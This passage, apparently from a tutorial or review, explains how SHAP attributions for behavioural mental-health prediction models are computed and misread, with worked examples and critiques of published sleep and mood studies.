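Researchers therefore have to measure the size of the error in each study, and they often don't. None of the 71 empirical studies examined in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* reports a calibration measure. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), which re-evaluated published clinical prediction tasks, advises against routine rebalancing when the aim is a reliable risk estimate. Recalibrating a rebalanced model often helps, but the explanation then has to be recalculated too, or its bars will add up to the old risk.

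### The bar plot and mean absolute SHAP

Each bar in the usual bar plot shows the average size of a feature's SHAP values across the dataset, ignoring whether they are positive or negative. The longest bar comes first, and colour has no meaning in this version. The documentation of SHAP's *bar plot* also shows a version for a single patient, which keeps the signs, and one with separate bars for groups such as men and women.

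This average, the mean absolute SHAP, is not an effect size because it depends on how common the feature is. Take a yes-or-no feature that raises the log-odds by b and does not interact with anything else. If a share p of people have it, and those same people are the reference group, its mean absolute SHAP is 2p(1 − p)b. Some invented numbers show what follows:

| Feature and setting | Share with the feature | Difference in log-odds (b) | SHAP value if present | SHAP value if absent | Mean absolute SHAP |
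|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor sleep, general population | 50% | 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Past psychiatric admission, general population | 2% | 3.0 | +2.94 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Past psychiatric admission, specialist clinic | 50% | 3.0 | +1.50 | −1.50 | 1.50 |

In the general population, poor sleep ranks above a past admission, even though an admission multiplies the odds by 20 and poor sleep by only 1.6. In the specialist clinic, the bar for past admission is more than twelve times as long as in the general population, although an admission still multiplies the odds by 20. A ranking of "top predictors" therefore depends on both the model and the people in the dataset, and it can't be applied to another clinic.

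A bar shows only a feature's mean absolute SHAP value, so a reader can also miss an interaction. In Ben's tree, with the community reference group, that mean is 0.36 for activity. The individual values range from −0.9 for active people who sleep badly to +0.5 for inactive people who sleep badly, and the tree doesn't use activity for the 60 people who sleep longer.

### The beeswarm plot

A beeswarm plot gives each feature a row and each person a dot in that row. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and dots pile up where many people have similar values. The dot's colour shows the person's value for the feature, usually from blue for low to red for high, and does not represent risk. For hours slept, red means long sleep, and for "lives alone", red means yes.

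A beeswarm plot shows every person, so it reveals the rare but strong contributions that a bar plot averages away. In Lundberg and colleagues' model of mortality, many medical test results had long tails to the right, meaning that they barely changed the prediction for most people but raised it a great deal for a few. However, the rows follow the same ranking as the bar plot, and the software shows only the first ten unless the researcher changes the setting. A feature that strongly affects the prediction for 2% of patients may therefore not appear at all. SHAP's documentation for the *beeswarm plot* suggests sorting by the largest absolute value instead to find features with a high impact on individuals.

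Padmanabhan and colleagues add that a value coloured as "high" is high only relative to the other people in the data, so it may be medically normal or reflect good control on treatment.

### The dependence plot

A dependence plot shows one feature in more detail, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis, its SHAP value on the vertical axis, and one dot per person. Researchers can colour the dots by a second feature, and the software can pick the one that seems to interact most strongly with the first.

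According to SHAP's documentation, vertical spread in a *scatter plot* comes from interactions between features. If people of the same age have different SHAP values for age, the effect of age on the model's prediction depends on something else about them. Lundberg and colleagues found such an interaction in a model of mortality, where a blood pressure of 180 mmHg affected the prediction more in younger people than in older people.

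A dependence plot doesn't show how one patient's prediction would change if the feature changed, because the SHAP values of other features can change too. In Ben's tree, among people who sleep six hours or more, the SHAP value for activity is +0.1 if activity is low and −0.3 if it is higher. Becoming more active would lower that value by 0.4 but leave the output at −1.0, because the SHAP value for sleep would rise from −1.1 to −0.7. The dependence plot for activity doesn't show that rise.

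*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious case in a model of heart disease. The SHAP values for age rose with age among similar patients, but when the researchers increased one patient's age and held everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell. The paper also shows a patient whose closest neighbours were nearly the same age but had SHAP values for age with opposite signs. A SHAP value for one patient may therefore not hold for another similar patient.

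To test this reading directly, they take the patient's 50 nearest neighbours, vary the age of each, and draw the largest and smallest changes in the prediction as dotted lines around the plot. The plot is a fair guide to how the prediction changes with age in patients like this one if the lines are close together, but not if they are far apart. For a single patient, an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot is simpler, since it shows the model's prediction as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. Both methods describe only the model, so they can't show whether a real change in the feature would help the patient.

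### An explanation is not evidence that the prediction is right

The SHAP calculation uses the model's output, not the patient's actual outcome, so Ben's waterfall plot would stay the same if he turned out not to be depressed. Even with a well-calibrated model, about 72 of every 100 people given a 28% risk will not have the condition, and each of them still gets a complete set of contributions. Those contributions may sound convincing because short sleep and inactivity are plausible reasons to suspect depression in anyone.

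SHAP values add up exactly even when the model is useless. They would still do so if a researcher shuffled the labels before training, so that "depressed" was attached to people at random. Padmanabhan and colleagues drew their example plots from a random forest that they hadn't tested on separate data, because they only wanted to demonstrate the methods. They note that the model's patterns broadly match what cardiologists know, but warn that this does not establish clinical validity.

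SHAP can help researchers examine a model's errors if they apply it to the errors directly. Lundberg and colleagues used it to explain a model's error on each case instead of its prediction, which requires knowing the true outcome. They simulated the use of a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, and deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through. They could not see the swap in the overall error, but they could see when it began from one room's contribution to the error. An ordinary waterfall or beeswarm plot does not show contributions to the error.

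### Two sleep studies and their wording

Liu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Sleep Disturbance Subgroups and Identifying Associated Factors*, used XGBoost to sort 6,920 Chinese nurses into three groups by the severity of their sleep problems. They describe SHAP values as contributions to "the model's classification output", measured from the base value. They state that these values show statistical associations in data collected at one point in time, not evidence of causes.

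In *Development and validation of an explainable machine learning model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) predicted poor sleep in 471 older adults with several chronic diseases, also using data collected only once. In the methods section, they first describe a feature's importance "in predicting sleep disorders", then interpret a positive SHAP value as an association with higher risk. In the results, they write that frailty, living alone and five other features "increased the risk of sleep disorders", without new evidence to support the change in wording. In the discussion, also without new evidence, they recommend avoiding living alone as a way to prevent these disorders.

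One sentence in the results reports that "no frailty" had an influence of −0.238 on a patient's risk, but it gives no unit. The number would mean a drop of 24 percentage points if it is a probability, or about 6 points from a starting risk of 50% if it is in log-odds. If the unit is log-odds, a safer sentence would be "Compared with the model's average output, the absence of frailty lowered this patient's output by 0.238 log-odds"; otherwise, the sentence should name the correct unit.

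Wang and colleagues also ran a logistic regression on the same seven features. Frailty, nutrition and anxiety were no longer statistically significant once the regression included all seven, even though frailty ranked first by SHAP. The two results are compatible, because a model can rely on a feature whose separate association is too uncertain to detect. But Wang and colleagues write in their discussion that the regression confirmed all seven as risk factors, when only four remained significant.

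Another problem is that the validation results don't match the paper's validation set, which has 39 poor sleepers and 102 others. The reported accuracy of 0.798 is exactly halfway between the sensitivity of 0.846 (the share of poor sleepers the model caught) and the specificity of 0.750 (the share of other people it correctly cleared), which is only possible if the two groups were the same size. The researchers seem to have tested the model on balanced data. If so, its good calibration there is weak evidence that it would be well calibrated in a population where 28% sleep poorly.

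A carefully worded study can still make the same kind of mistake. Liu and colleagues write that they created artificial records only in the training data. Yet their table of participants lists 12,459 records, exactly three times the 4,153 nurses in the largest group, and the test set contains 30% of those records. This suggests that they balanced the groups before separating the test set. A model trained on those records would start every nurse at about a one-in-three chance of belonging to the severe group, when only 10% of the nurses actually did. One of their captions also wrongly describes red arrows as "elevated risk of disability", an outcome that the study did not measure.

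## What happens to the attributions when behavioural features are correlated?

Behavioural features rarely vary independently. People who sleep badly often move less and go out less, so a model can learn much the same thing from any of these features. The prediction alone then doesn't determine how much credit each should get, and different versions of SHAP can rank the features differently for the same patient. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), a study of students using tutoring software, points out that such correlations come from how people behave, so switching to another version of SHAP can't remove them.

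### Three ways to divide the same prediction

In the 100-person tree, Ben sleeps five hours, has low activity and gets an output of +2.0 log-odds, measured from a base value of 0. Comparing all three versions requires one more fact, which is how active the 60 longer sleepers are. Suppose that 6 of them have low activity. (The reference-group example in the previous section assumed 30, so its numbers were different.)

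| | Low activity | Higher activity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 hours | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 6 hours or more | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

Short sleep and low activity now have a correlation of about 0.66. The predictions stay the same because the tree sends everyone who sleeps longer to the same leaf.

The interventional and conditional value functions are

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

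Here f is the model's output, x holds the patient's feature values and X holds those of a randomly chosen person. S and S̄ are the groups of known and unknown features, and 𝔼 means an average. The interventional version fills in the unknown features from everyone in the background data, while the conditional version uses only people who share the patient's known values.

Both versions give 0 when nothing is known and 2.0 when both features are known. They differ when only one is known. For interventional SHAP, with all 100 people as background data:

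- Only sleep known: Ben's five hours replace everyone's sleep, and people keep their own activity. The 36 with low activity get +2.0 and the other 64 get 0.0, so the average is 0.72.
- Only activity known: Ben's low activity replaces everyone's activity, and people keep their own sleep. The 40 short sleepers get +2.0 and the other 60 get −1.0, so the average is 0.2.

Sleep's SHAP value is therefore ½ × (0.72 − 0) + ½ × (2.0 − 0.2) = 1.26. Activity's is ½ × (0.2 − 0) + ½ × (2.0 − 0.72) = 0.74.

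For conditional SHAP:

- Only sleep known: of the 40 short sleepers, 30 get +2.0 and 10 get 0.0, so the average is 1.5.
- Only activity known: of the 36 people with low activity, 30 get +2.0 and 6 get −1.0, so the average is also 1.5.

Each feature adds 1.5 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so each gets 1.0.

| | Path-dependent | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output, only sleep known | 1.5 | 0.72 | 1.5 |
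| Average output, only activity known | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| SHAP value of sleep | **1.65** | **1.26** | **1.0** |
| SHAP value of activity | **0.35** | **0.74** | **1.0** |

These results are all arithmetically correct, and each pair adds up to 2.0, but the three versions measure different things. Interventional SHAP measures how the output changes when someone edits one entry in a record and leaves the others alone. Conditional SHAP measures how the expected output changes when someone learns one fact about Ben and takes into account what it suggests about his other features. Among people with low activity, 83% are short sleepers, so activity's conditional attribution partly reflects what it suggests about sleep.

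Path-dependent SHAP mixes the two approaches in this tree. It matches conditional SHAP when only sleep is known and interventional SHAP when only activity is known, because the tree splits on sleep first. If sleep and activity were independent, all three versions would give the same result.

### Should an explanation follow the model or the data?

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using conditional averages. Because these averages are hard to compute, they approximated them by treating the features as independent, which leads to the interventional formula. In 2019, two groups drew opposite conclusions from this.

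Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, kept the conditional definition and tried to improve the approximation. They argue that when only some of a patient's features are known, the value function should be close to the model's actual output for that patient. The conditional average is the best guess as measured by expected squared error. On this view, a guess about Ben wastes information if it ignores how inactive short sleepers tend to be.

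They tested their methods in simulations. In one with ten correlated features and an XGBoost model, the standard approximation differed from the true SHAP values by 1.18 on average, and their best method by 0.20. Path-dependent TreeSHAP did no better than the standard approximation. However, the "true" values were the conditional ones, so the simulation shows which method comes closest to the conditional definition, but not whether that definition is the right one.

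The choice of method can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues also explained a model of mortgage default with 28 features in 12 groups. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their method lowered it most under the standard approximation.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the approximation is itself the right quantity. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into an algorithm. A person's sleep and activity may share causes and change together, but anyone can change one input to the algorithm and leave the rest as they are. To measure an input's effect on the output, they set it to the patient's value and average the output over the other inputs as they normally occur, which gives the interventional formula. This requires no knowledge of what causes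 what in the patient's life, so it reveals nothing about those causes.

Their main example has two yes-or-no features that always agree, and a model that uses only one of them. Suppose a watch and a diary both record whether someone slept badly, and the model uses only the watch. Its output is 1 after a bad night and 0 after a good one, and half of all nights are bad, so the output after a bad night is 0.5 above average. For a bad night, interventional SHAP gives the watch 0.5 and the diary 0. Conditional SHAP gives each of them 0.25, even though the diary has no effect on the model's output.

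### The cost of each version

Interventional SHAP relies on combinations of behaviour that are rare or impossible. In Ben's case, when only activity is known, 60% of the average comes from inactive people who sleep six hours or more, although only 17% of the inactive people in the data sleep that long. With more detailed features, the same procedure can produce someone who sleeps nine hours during six hours in bed, or walks 15,000 steps without an active minute.

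The trees still assign these imaginary people to a leaf and return a prediction, but no training data support it. Two models could therefore make identical predictions for every real patient and still get different interventional explanations, because their predictions differ for people who can't exist. Conditional SHAP avoids this by averaging only over feature combinations that occur.

The drawback of conditional SHAP is that it credits features the model does not use, such as the diary. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* with health-survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation, conditional SHAP gave it credit because it correlates with the features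 in the model, and gave the other features relatively less. A clinician looking at that plot would wrongly conclude that the model had used the patient's body mass index.

Chen and colleagues suggest that this could help detect bias, because it may expose a model that relies on stand-ins for a characteristic its developers excluded. They add that a simple correlation analysis can also find such stand-ins.

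Conditional averages are also hard to estimate. Ben's tree has two yes-or-no features, so 36 people match him on activity. With a dozen finely measured features, often nobody matches a patient exactly. Aas and colleagues deal with this by assuming a mathematical form for the joint distribution of the features, or by giving more weight to people who are similar to the patient. The explanation then depends on a second model that describes how behaviours occur together, which can also be wrong.

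### Choosing a version by its purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP values depends on what someone wants to know, because interventional values are "true to the model" and conditional values are "true to the data".

Their example in favour of the interventional version is a bank explaining a refused loan. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value. Then they replaced the top-ranked features with average values, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because some of the top features in the conditional ranking had little effect on the model's output. This result is close to guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional SHAP value is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, and setting the feature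 to its average changes the output by exactly that amount.

They argue for conditional SHAP with the example of a search for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to a drug. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a Lasso model, a type of regression that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional SHAP ranked more of the 40 genes near the top than interventional SHAP did, because it also credited informative genes that the model had left out. In a second test, they replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, a related type of regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes, so interventional SHAP could also share the credit among them.

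The same distinction applies in mental health. Suppose a clinician suspects that Ben's watch recorded his sleep wrongly and wants to know how much the error could affect his prediction. Conditional values would be misleading, because part of the credit given to sleep could come from what it suggests about other features, and correcting the sleep record wouldn't change their recorded values. A research team choosing which behaviours to measure in its next study has a better reason to use conditional values, since a useful behaviour shouldn't get zero credit just because this model relied on a substitute.

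Chen and colleagues consider the interventional version best for most explanations, because most aim to explain a model. That seems right for a plot of one patient's prediction, as long as the clinician remembers that a behaviour with a SHAP value of zero may still be related to depression.

### Path-dependent SHAP does neither consistently

Path-dependent SHAP is harder to defend for correlated features because it can give different attributions for trees that always produce the same output. Suppose Ben's tree split on activity first and then on sleep in both branches, with the same output for every combination of answers. The average output with only sleep known would fall from 1.5 to 0.72, and the average with only activity known would rise from 0.2 to 1.5. Sleep would get 0.61 and activity 1.39, so their ranking would reverse even though nobody's prediction had changed. The interventional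 and conditional values would stay the same.

Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, constructed a similar pair of trees. The two trees compute the same function, but path-dependent SHAP ranks a different feature first for at least 27% of the data points. They chose the numbers so that the first splits in the two trees separate the data almost equally well. A small change in the training data could therefore decide which tree a training algorithm builds, and with it which feature ranks first.

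They also show that path-dependent SHAP does not in general approach either the interventional or the conditional values, however large the dataset, which is a reason not to treat it as a faster way to get conditional values. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* describes it as roughly "true to the data", but this is true only in the sense that it uses the training counts stored in the trees.

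Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, measured how far path-dependent TreeSHAP values are from the conditional Shapley values. They simulated five features with pairwise correlations of 0.7, trained a random forest on 10,000 records and explained 1,000 new ones. The relative errors of the five SHAP values added up to 3.31 on average, or about 66% per feature. Their method, which counts the training records compatible with each leaf, reduced the total to 0.90, or 18% per feature. TreeSHAP performed well when the features were independent but fell behind their method as the correlation increased.

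Amoukou and colleagues call TreeSHAP "highly biased" on this evidence. They measure bias against the conditional definition, so a reader who prefers the interventional one would need a different test. Their method is slower than TreeSHAP, taking about a minute rather than three seconds for 1,000 records with 12 features.

The choice of version can matter just as much in ordinary use. *A Model Explanation Framework Aligning Shapley Contributions and Permutation Feature Importance* (Wang, Mao and colleagues) compared the two versions in the SHAP software on a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. Job level and monthly income had a correlation of 0.95. Path-dependent SHAP ranked job level fourth and left income out of the top ten, while interventional SHAP ranked income first and left job level out. A manager could take the first list as advice to promote people and the second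 as advice to pay them more.

Wang and colleagues prefer the interventional version because it agrees better with permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one feature's values worsens a model's performance. They treat the permutation ranking as the ground truth, but it can understate the importance of correlated features. If income is shuffled, the model can still use job level, which may be why neither feature appears in the permutation top ten.

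Wang and colleagues also use correlation to explain why satisfaction with the work environment ranked 27th in the path-dependent list but third in the interventional one. They suggest that path-dependent SHAP moved credit from satisfaction to three job roles, but the correlations they report between those roles and low satisfaction are all below 0.02. Something other than correlation probably caused most of the gap.

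### Splitting one behaviour into several features

A ranking also depends on how many features researchers use to measure each behaviour. Suppose a model has one feature for sleep, with a mean absolute SHAP of 1.2, and one for conflict at home, with 0.8. The researchers then replace the sleep feature with two that are almost interchangeable, hours asleep and time in bed. If the trees use both equally, each gets about half of the credit:

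| Rank | One sleep feature | Two sleep features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sleep, 1.2 | Conflict, 0.8 |
| 2 | Conflict, 0.8 | Hours asleep, 0.6 |
| 3 | | Time in bed, 0.6 |

The model relies on sleep as much as before and its predictions barely change, but conflict is now the "top predictor". Wearable devices make this problem likely because they record the same behaviour in many ways. In their Garmin study of bipolar disorder, Wu and colleagues used steps, floors climbed, resting heart rate and average heart rate as separate features. A ranking of such features depends partly on how the manufacturer summarises its sensor data.

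The two sleep features may not get equal credit. If the first tree in a boosted model uses hours asleep, it removes much of the error that time in bed could also have explained, so later trees gain less from using time in bed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) shows that in an idealised model of boosting, the favoured feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, that is about five times as much. The two features would then get roughly 1.0 and 0.2, and sleep would again rank above conflict. Random forests have less of this problem, because their trees don't build on each other and the gap shrinks as the forest grows.

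When features are correlated, chance can decide which one the model favours. If two features are equally informative, retraining the model with a different random seed can swap their order in the attribution ranking up to half of the time. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also proved that with correlated features, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete (placing every feature above or below every other) at the same time.

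Their remedy gives up completeness. They average the SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and report a tie when the features are interchangeable. This suits a general statement about which behaviours predict depression, but it suits a waterfall plot less well because the patient's prediction usually comes from one model, while the average describes all the retrained models.

Conditional SHAP can split credit even when the model doesn't. Suppose everyone in Ben's dataset also keeps a sleep diary that always agrees with the watch, and the tree uses only the watch. Adding the diary to the explanation gives:

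| Version | Sleep (watch) | Sleep (diary) | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | 1.65 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Interventional | 1.26 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Conditional | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

Under conditional SHAP, sleep and activity were tied at 1.0 before the diary was included. Activity now ranks first, although the diary added no information and the tree is the same.

### Grouping features, and what it leaves unsolved

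One remedy is to present related features together. Aas and colleagues point out that highly correlated features may each miss a top-ten list but make it as a group. In the example with conflict, adding the SHAP values of the two sleep features restores sleep to 1.2 and to first place, if the two values have the same sign for each person.

Researchers who combine features in a bar plot should first add the signed values for each person, then average the sizes of those totals across people. If hours asleep gets +0.6 and time in bed gets −0.6 for the same person, their combined contribution is zero, but adding their sizes would give 1.2. Readers who have only a published bar plot can't add the signed values, so adding the bars gives them only an upper limit for the group.

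Adding the SHAP values of a group's features can also give a different result from calculating one SHAP value for the group. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) treats each group as a single player in the Shapley formula, so its features always become known together. In the diary example, the two conditional values for sleep add up to 1.17, which still includes the effect of measuring sleep twice. Treating the watch and diary as one group removes that effect, so sleep and activity each get 1.0, as they did before the diary was added.

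Jullum and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if the groups are independent of each other and the model adds up a separate part for each group. Ben's tree meets neither condition, since short sleep and low activity often occur together and the effect of activity depends on sleep. Models of behaviour will rarely meet them either.

The same issue affects survey questions with several possible answers. Researchers often convert a question such as marital status into a set of yes-or-no features, then add up their SHAP values. Amoukou and colleagues show that for conditional SHAP, this sum generally differs from the value of the original question. In one of their examples, even the sign depended on how they encoded the answers.

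Researchers also have to choose the groups. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features either by meaning or by how strongly they depend on each other, and say there is no gold standard. The two approaches can produce different groups. For example, time spent at home might belong with social contact by meaning but follow step count more closely in the data. The choice affects the ranking, because a broad "lifestyle" group can come first simply by containing more features than the others. Fixing the groups before calculating any SHAP values would at least prevent researchers from choosing the ones that produce the result they expected. Jullum and colleagues recommend explaining the same prediction with several groupings, which would show whether a conclusion depends on the choice.

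Grouping features can also hide the one that a clinician most needs to see. Early waking and long sleep may call for different questions in a consultation, but the plot combines them into a single bar for sleep.

When the groups are correlated with each other, grouping doesn't remove the need to choose between versions of SHAP either. With the watch and diary combined, sleep still gets 1.26 under interventional SHAP and 1.0 under conditional SHAP. A single group for sleep and activity would get 2.0 under all three versions. But that is the whole difference between Ben's prediction and the base value, so the explanation would no longer show his doctor how much of it to attribute to sleep and how much to activity.

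## How does timing change what a behavioural feature means?

A waterfall plot might give "slept five hours" a contribution of +0.8 without showing which nights that refers to or which days the prediction covers. The short nights could be a warning sign if they came before the depression, a symptom if they came during it, or a side effect if they followed a change of medication. No version of SHAP can distinguish these cases, because the calculation uses the feature values and the model's output but not the dates behind them.

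### Three tasks that can produce the same plot

Some models detect a condition that is already present, some forecast one that has yet to begin, and some tell people with a diagnosis apart from people without it. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning*, define detection and forecasting formally:

$$\hat y_T = f_{\text{det}}(x_1,\dots,x_T) \qquad\qquad \hat y_{T+\Delta} = f_{\text{fore}}(x_1,\dots,x_T)$$

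Here x₁ to x_T are a person's features on days 1 to T, and ŷ is the predicted mental state. The forecast horizon Δ is the number of days from day T to the day of the predicted state. Both formulas have the same inputs, so short sleep and low activity can rank highest in either task.

*Differentiating Pediatric Bipolar Disorder, Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder, and Other Psychopathologies* (Diler, Vahedifard and colleagues, 2025) used activity, sleep and self-rated energy to predict severe mood on the same day and the next day in the same 209 adolescents in a psychiatric hospital. The AUC was 0.85 for the same day and 0.80 for the next day. A day counted as severe if the patient rated either elated or depressed mood at 7 or more out of 10, so a feature that raises the predicted risk could point to either mood.

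In a study that separates patients from healthy people, each person's label stays the same however they feel that day. Wu and colleagues cite one by Jakobsen and colleagues, which distinguished depressed patients from controls by their movement with 84% accuracy. Low activity in such a model might reflect current symptoms, unemployment, long-term medication or anything else that differs between the groups. The model can therefore be accurate without helping clinicians notice when a patient is getting worse.

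### Feature windows and label windows

The feature window is the period the features describe, and the label window is the period the label describes. The label window is easy to misjudge because a questionnaire has a single completion date but usually covers the past week or two.

Feng and colleagues used phone data from 215 students to predict their scores on the PHQ-4, a four-item questionnaire about anxiety and depression. In testing, each model used the first week's data to predict the score at the end of the second week. This is not purely a seven-day forecast, because the PHQ-4 covers the previous two weeks, including the entire week the features came from. A student who was already depressed and sleeping badly in the first week could get a high score partly because of that week.

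If a questionnaire looks back over L days, the two windows are separate only when the horizon Δ is at least L days. Feng and colleagues used a 7-day horizon with a 14-day questionnaire, so their windows overlapped. Diler and colleagues used daily ratings, so a one-day horizon was enough to keep the windows separate.

Suppose a patient fills in a questionnaire on day 28, and it asks about days 15 to 28. The meaning of short sleep then depends on when the patient slept badly:

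| Days the sleep feature covers | What short sleep could be |
|---|---|
| 1–14 | A forerunner, or a symptom of an episode that began before day 15 |
| 15–21 | A symptom, or a forerunner of symptoms that began in the last week |
| 15–28 | A symptom, a cause or a consequence, in unknown order |

*Explainable AI for Depression Detection and Severity Classification From Activity Data* acknowledges this uncertainty about activity, which may both influence and reflect depression.

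Treatment can change sleep in any of these periods. If a doctor notices early signs of mania and prescribes a sedating drug, the patient may sleep longer just before the episode fully develops. A model could then learn to predict mania from long sleep, even though the long sleep resulted from the doctor's response to those early signs. Researchers need the dates of medication changes to check whether this has happened.

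### A detection model presented as a forecast

In their Garmin study of bipolar disorder, Wu and colleagues wanted to find early signs of upcoming mood symptoms. But they matched each weekly symptom score to sensor data from the same seven days, so their depression model detects depressive weeks rather than forecasting them.

In the SHAP plots, a resting heart rate above roughly 60 beats per minute, fewer than about 6,000 steps a day and less than about six hours of sleep each pushed the prediction towards depression. The paper concludes that high resting heart rate, low activity and insufficient sleep indicate "impending depressive symptoms", but the data show only that the model associated these patterns with weeks the patients had already rated as depressed.

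The weekly label also counts a good day in a bad week as depressive, so the plots can't show whether heart rate rose before or after mood fell. Medication is another possible explanation, since all the participants took some, mostly mood stabilisers and antipsychotics. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that drug type and dosing schedule, which they did not control for, could affect heart rate and activity.

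The researchers could use the same data to study forecasting by matching each week's features to the following week's score and leaving out weeks in which the patient was already above the cut-off. This would probably leave few cases to learn from, since only 338 of the 1,668 labelled days were depressive and many of those must have followed other depressive days.

### Moving the label forward by a day may not be enough

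Mood episodes last for weeks, so someone who is depressed today will probably be depressed tomorrow. A feature that is purely a symptom can therefore "predict" the next day's depression.

In a hypothetical group of patients, 15% of days fall within a depressive episode, and each episode lasts 30 days on average. Patients sleep too little on 60% of the days in an episode and on 20% of other days, and their sleep never changes before an episode begins. The chance of being depressed is about 34% on the day after a short sleep and 8% on the day after a longer one. A model would give last night's short sleep a substantial SHAP value, although sleep does not help predict when the next episode will start.

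The same problem can arise in real studies. *Accurately predicting mood episodes in mood disorder patients* (Lim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) used Fitbit sleep records from 168 people with major depression or bipolar disorder to predict their state the next day. The AUCs were 0.80 for depressive, 0.98 for manic and 0.95 for hypomanic (milder manic) episodes. Of the 44,787 days, 6,955 fell within an episode. Clinicians recorded 235 new episodes over the whole follow-up, which also included days without sleep data, so at most about one in 30 of those 6,955 days was the first day of an episode. The AUCs probably reflect mostly how well the models recognise an episode in progress.

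Their SHAP plots also come from an easier test than their forecasts. For the plots, they trained a model on a random 80% of all days, so neighbouring days of one episode could fall in both the training and test data. That model reached an AUC of 0.925 for depression, compared with 0.80 when they trained on an early period and tested on later days.

The researchers checked whether medication changes explained their results. Among patients who had not changed their medication after an episode began, the AUC for depression was 0.90. They couldn't run this check for mania or hypomania, because only one manic and eight hypomanic episodes occurred in such patients. The link between sleep timing and mania in their plots could therefore partly reflect treatment.

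A forecast should at least beat the assumption that nothing will change. *The Dynamics of Mood in Bipolar Disorder* (Cochran and Vineyard, 2025) reviews a study by Moore and colleagues in which this assumption predicted next week's depression score better than more sophisticated models. It also describes a study of daily ratings from 84 people, in which the best model used the previous four days and explained about half of the variation in the next day's mood. The model's seven-day forecasts were less accurate and drifted towards each person's average.

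Researchers can test whether a behaviour comes before an episode by analysing only patients who are still well at the end of the feature window, or by adding the patient's current mood as a feature. In the invented example, adding mood would reduce sleep's interventional SHAP value to about zero, because a well-fitted model would no longer use sleep data in its predictions.

When a model has separate features for sleep one, two and three nights ago, the trees may divide the credit between those nights more or less by chance, because sleep on neighbouring nights is correlated. A high rank for "sleep three nights ago" is therefore weak evidence of a three-day warning.

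### What an average over several days hides

Models of behaviour often use a weekly average as a single feature. Four very different weeks can have the same one:

| Hours slept on seven nights | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4, 10, 4, 10, 4, 10, 7 | 7 | 3.0 |
| 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 7 | 2.2 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 7 | 2.2 |

A model whose only sleep feature is mean sleep treats all four weeks alike. Adding the standard deviation, a measure of how much the nights vary, separates the steady week from the others. The standard deviation doesn't distinguish a patient whose sleep is getting shorter from one whose sleep is getting longer, because it ignores the order of the nights. Neither feature includes the time of day, so sleeping from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. looks the same as sleeping from 4 a.m. to 11 a.m.

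The BipoSense study in Dresden compared averages with variability directly, using ordinary statistical models without SHAP. *Can Sleep Parameters Predict Upcoming Mood Episodes in Bipolar Disorder?* (Ulrichsen, Mühlbauer and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,587 days of data from 29 patients who were in remission when they joined. Each evening, the patients marked in an app which hours they had spent asleep, awake in bed or up. Psychologists interviewed them every two weeks for a year to identify new episodes. This design separates the days before an episode from the days within it, which weekly self-ratings like those in the Garmin study can't do reliably.

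The researchers compared patients' sleep before and during episodes with their sleep when well. They measured sleep duration, time awake in bed, time of falling asleep and time of waking against each patient's own average. Of 40 comparisons of mean sleep, eight were statistically significant before the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and one afterwards. That one was earlier waking more than two weeks into a depressive episode, which is too late to serve as a warning. Patients slept 7.87 hours on average when well and 7.93 hours in the second week before a depressive episode.

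Variability did better, with 14 of 19 significant results remaining significant after the correction. The researchers calculated it for each day as the standard deviation over the previous seven nights. Seven of the 14 results concerned the two weeks before an episode. Sleep duration and waking time became more variable before depression, while sleep generally became more regular before mania or hypomania.

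These results are still far from providing a usable warning. Each extra hour in the standard deviation of sleep duration was associated with about 50% higher odds that a day fell in the week before a depressive episode rather than in a well period. Only about 2% of the days compared came from the week before an episode, so an extra hour raises that share to roughly 3%. The analysis was exploratory, and the day counts imply only about 26 depressive and 17 manic or hypomanic episodes with recorded lead-up periods. Ulrichsen and colleagues also defined those periods by date alone, so some patients may already have had mild symptoms during them.

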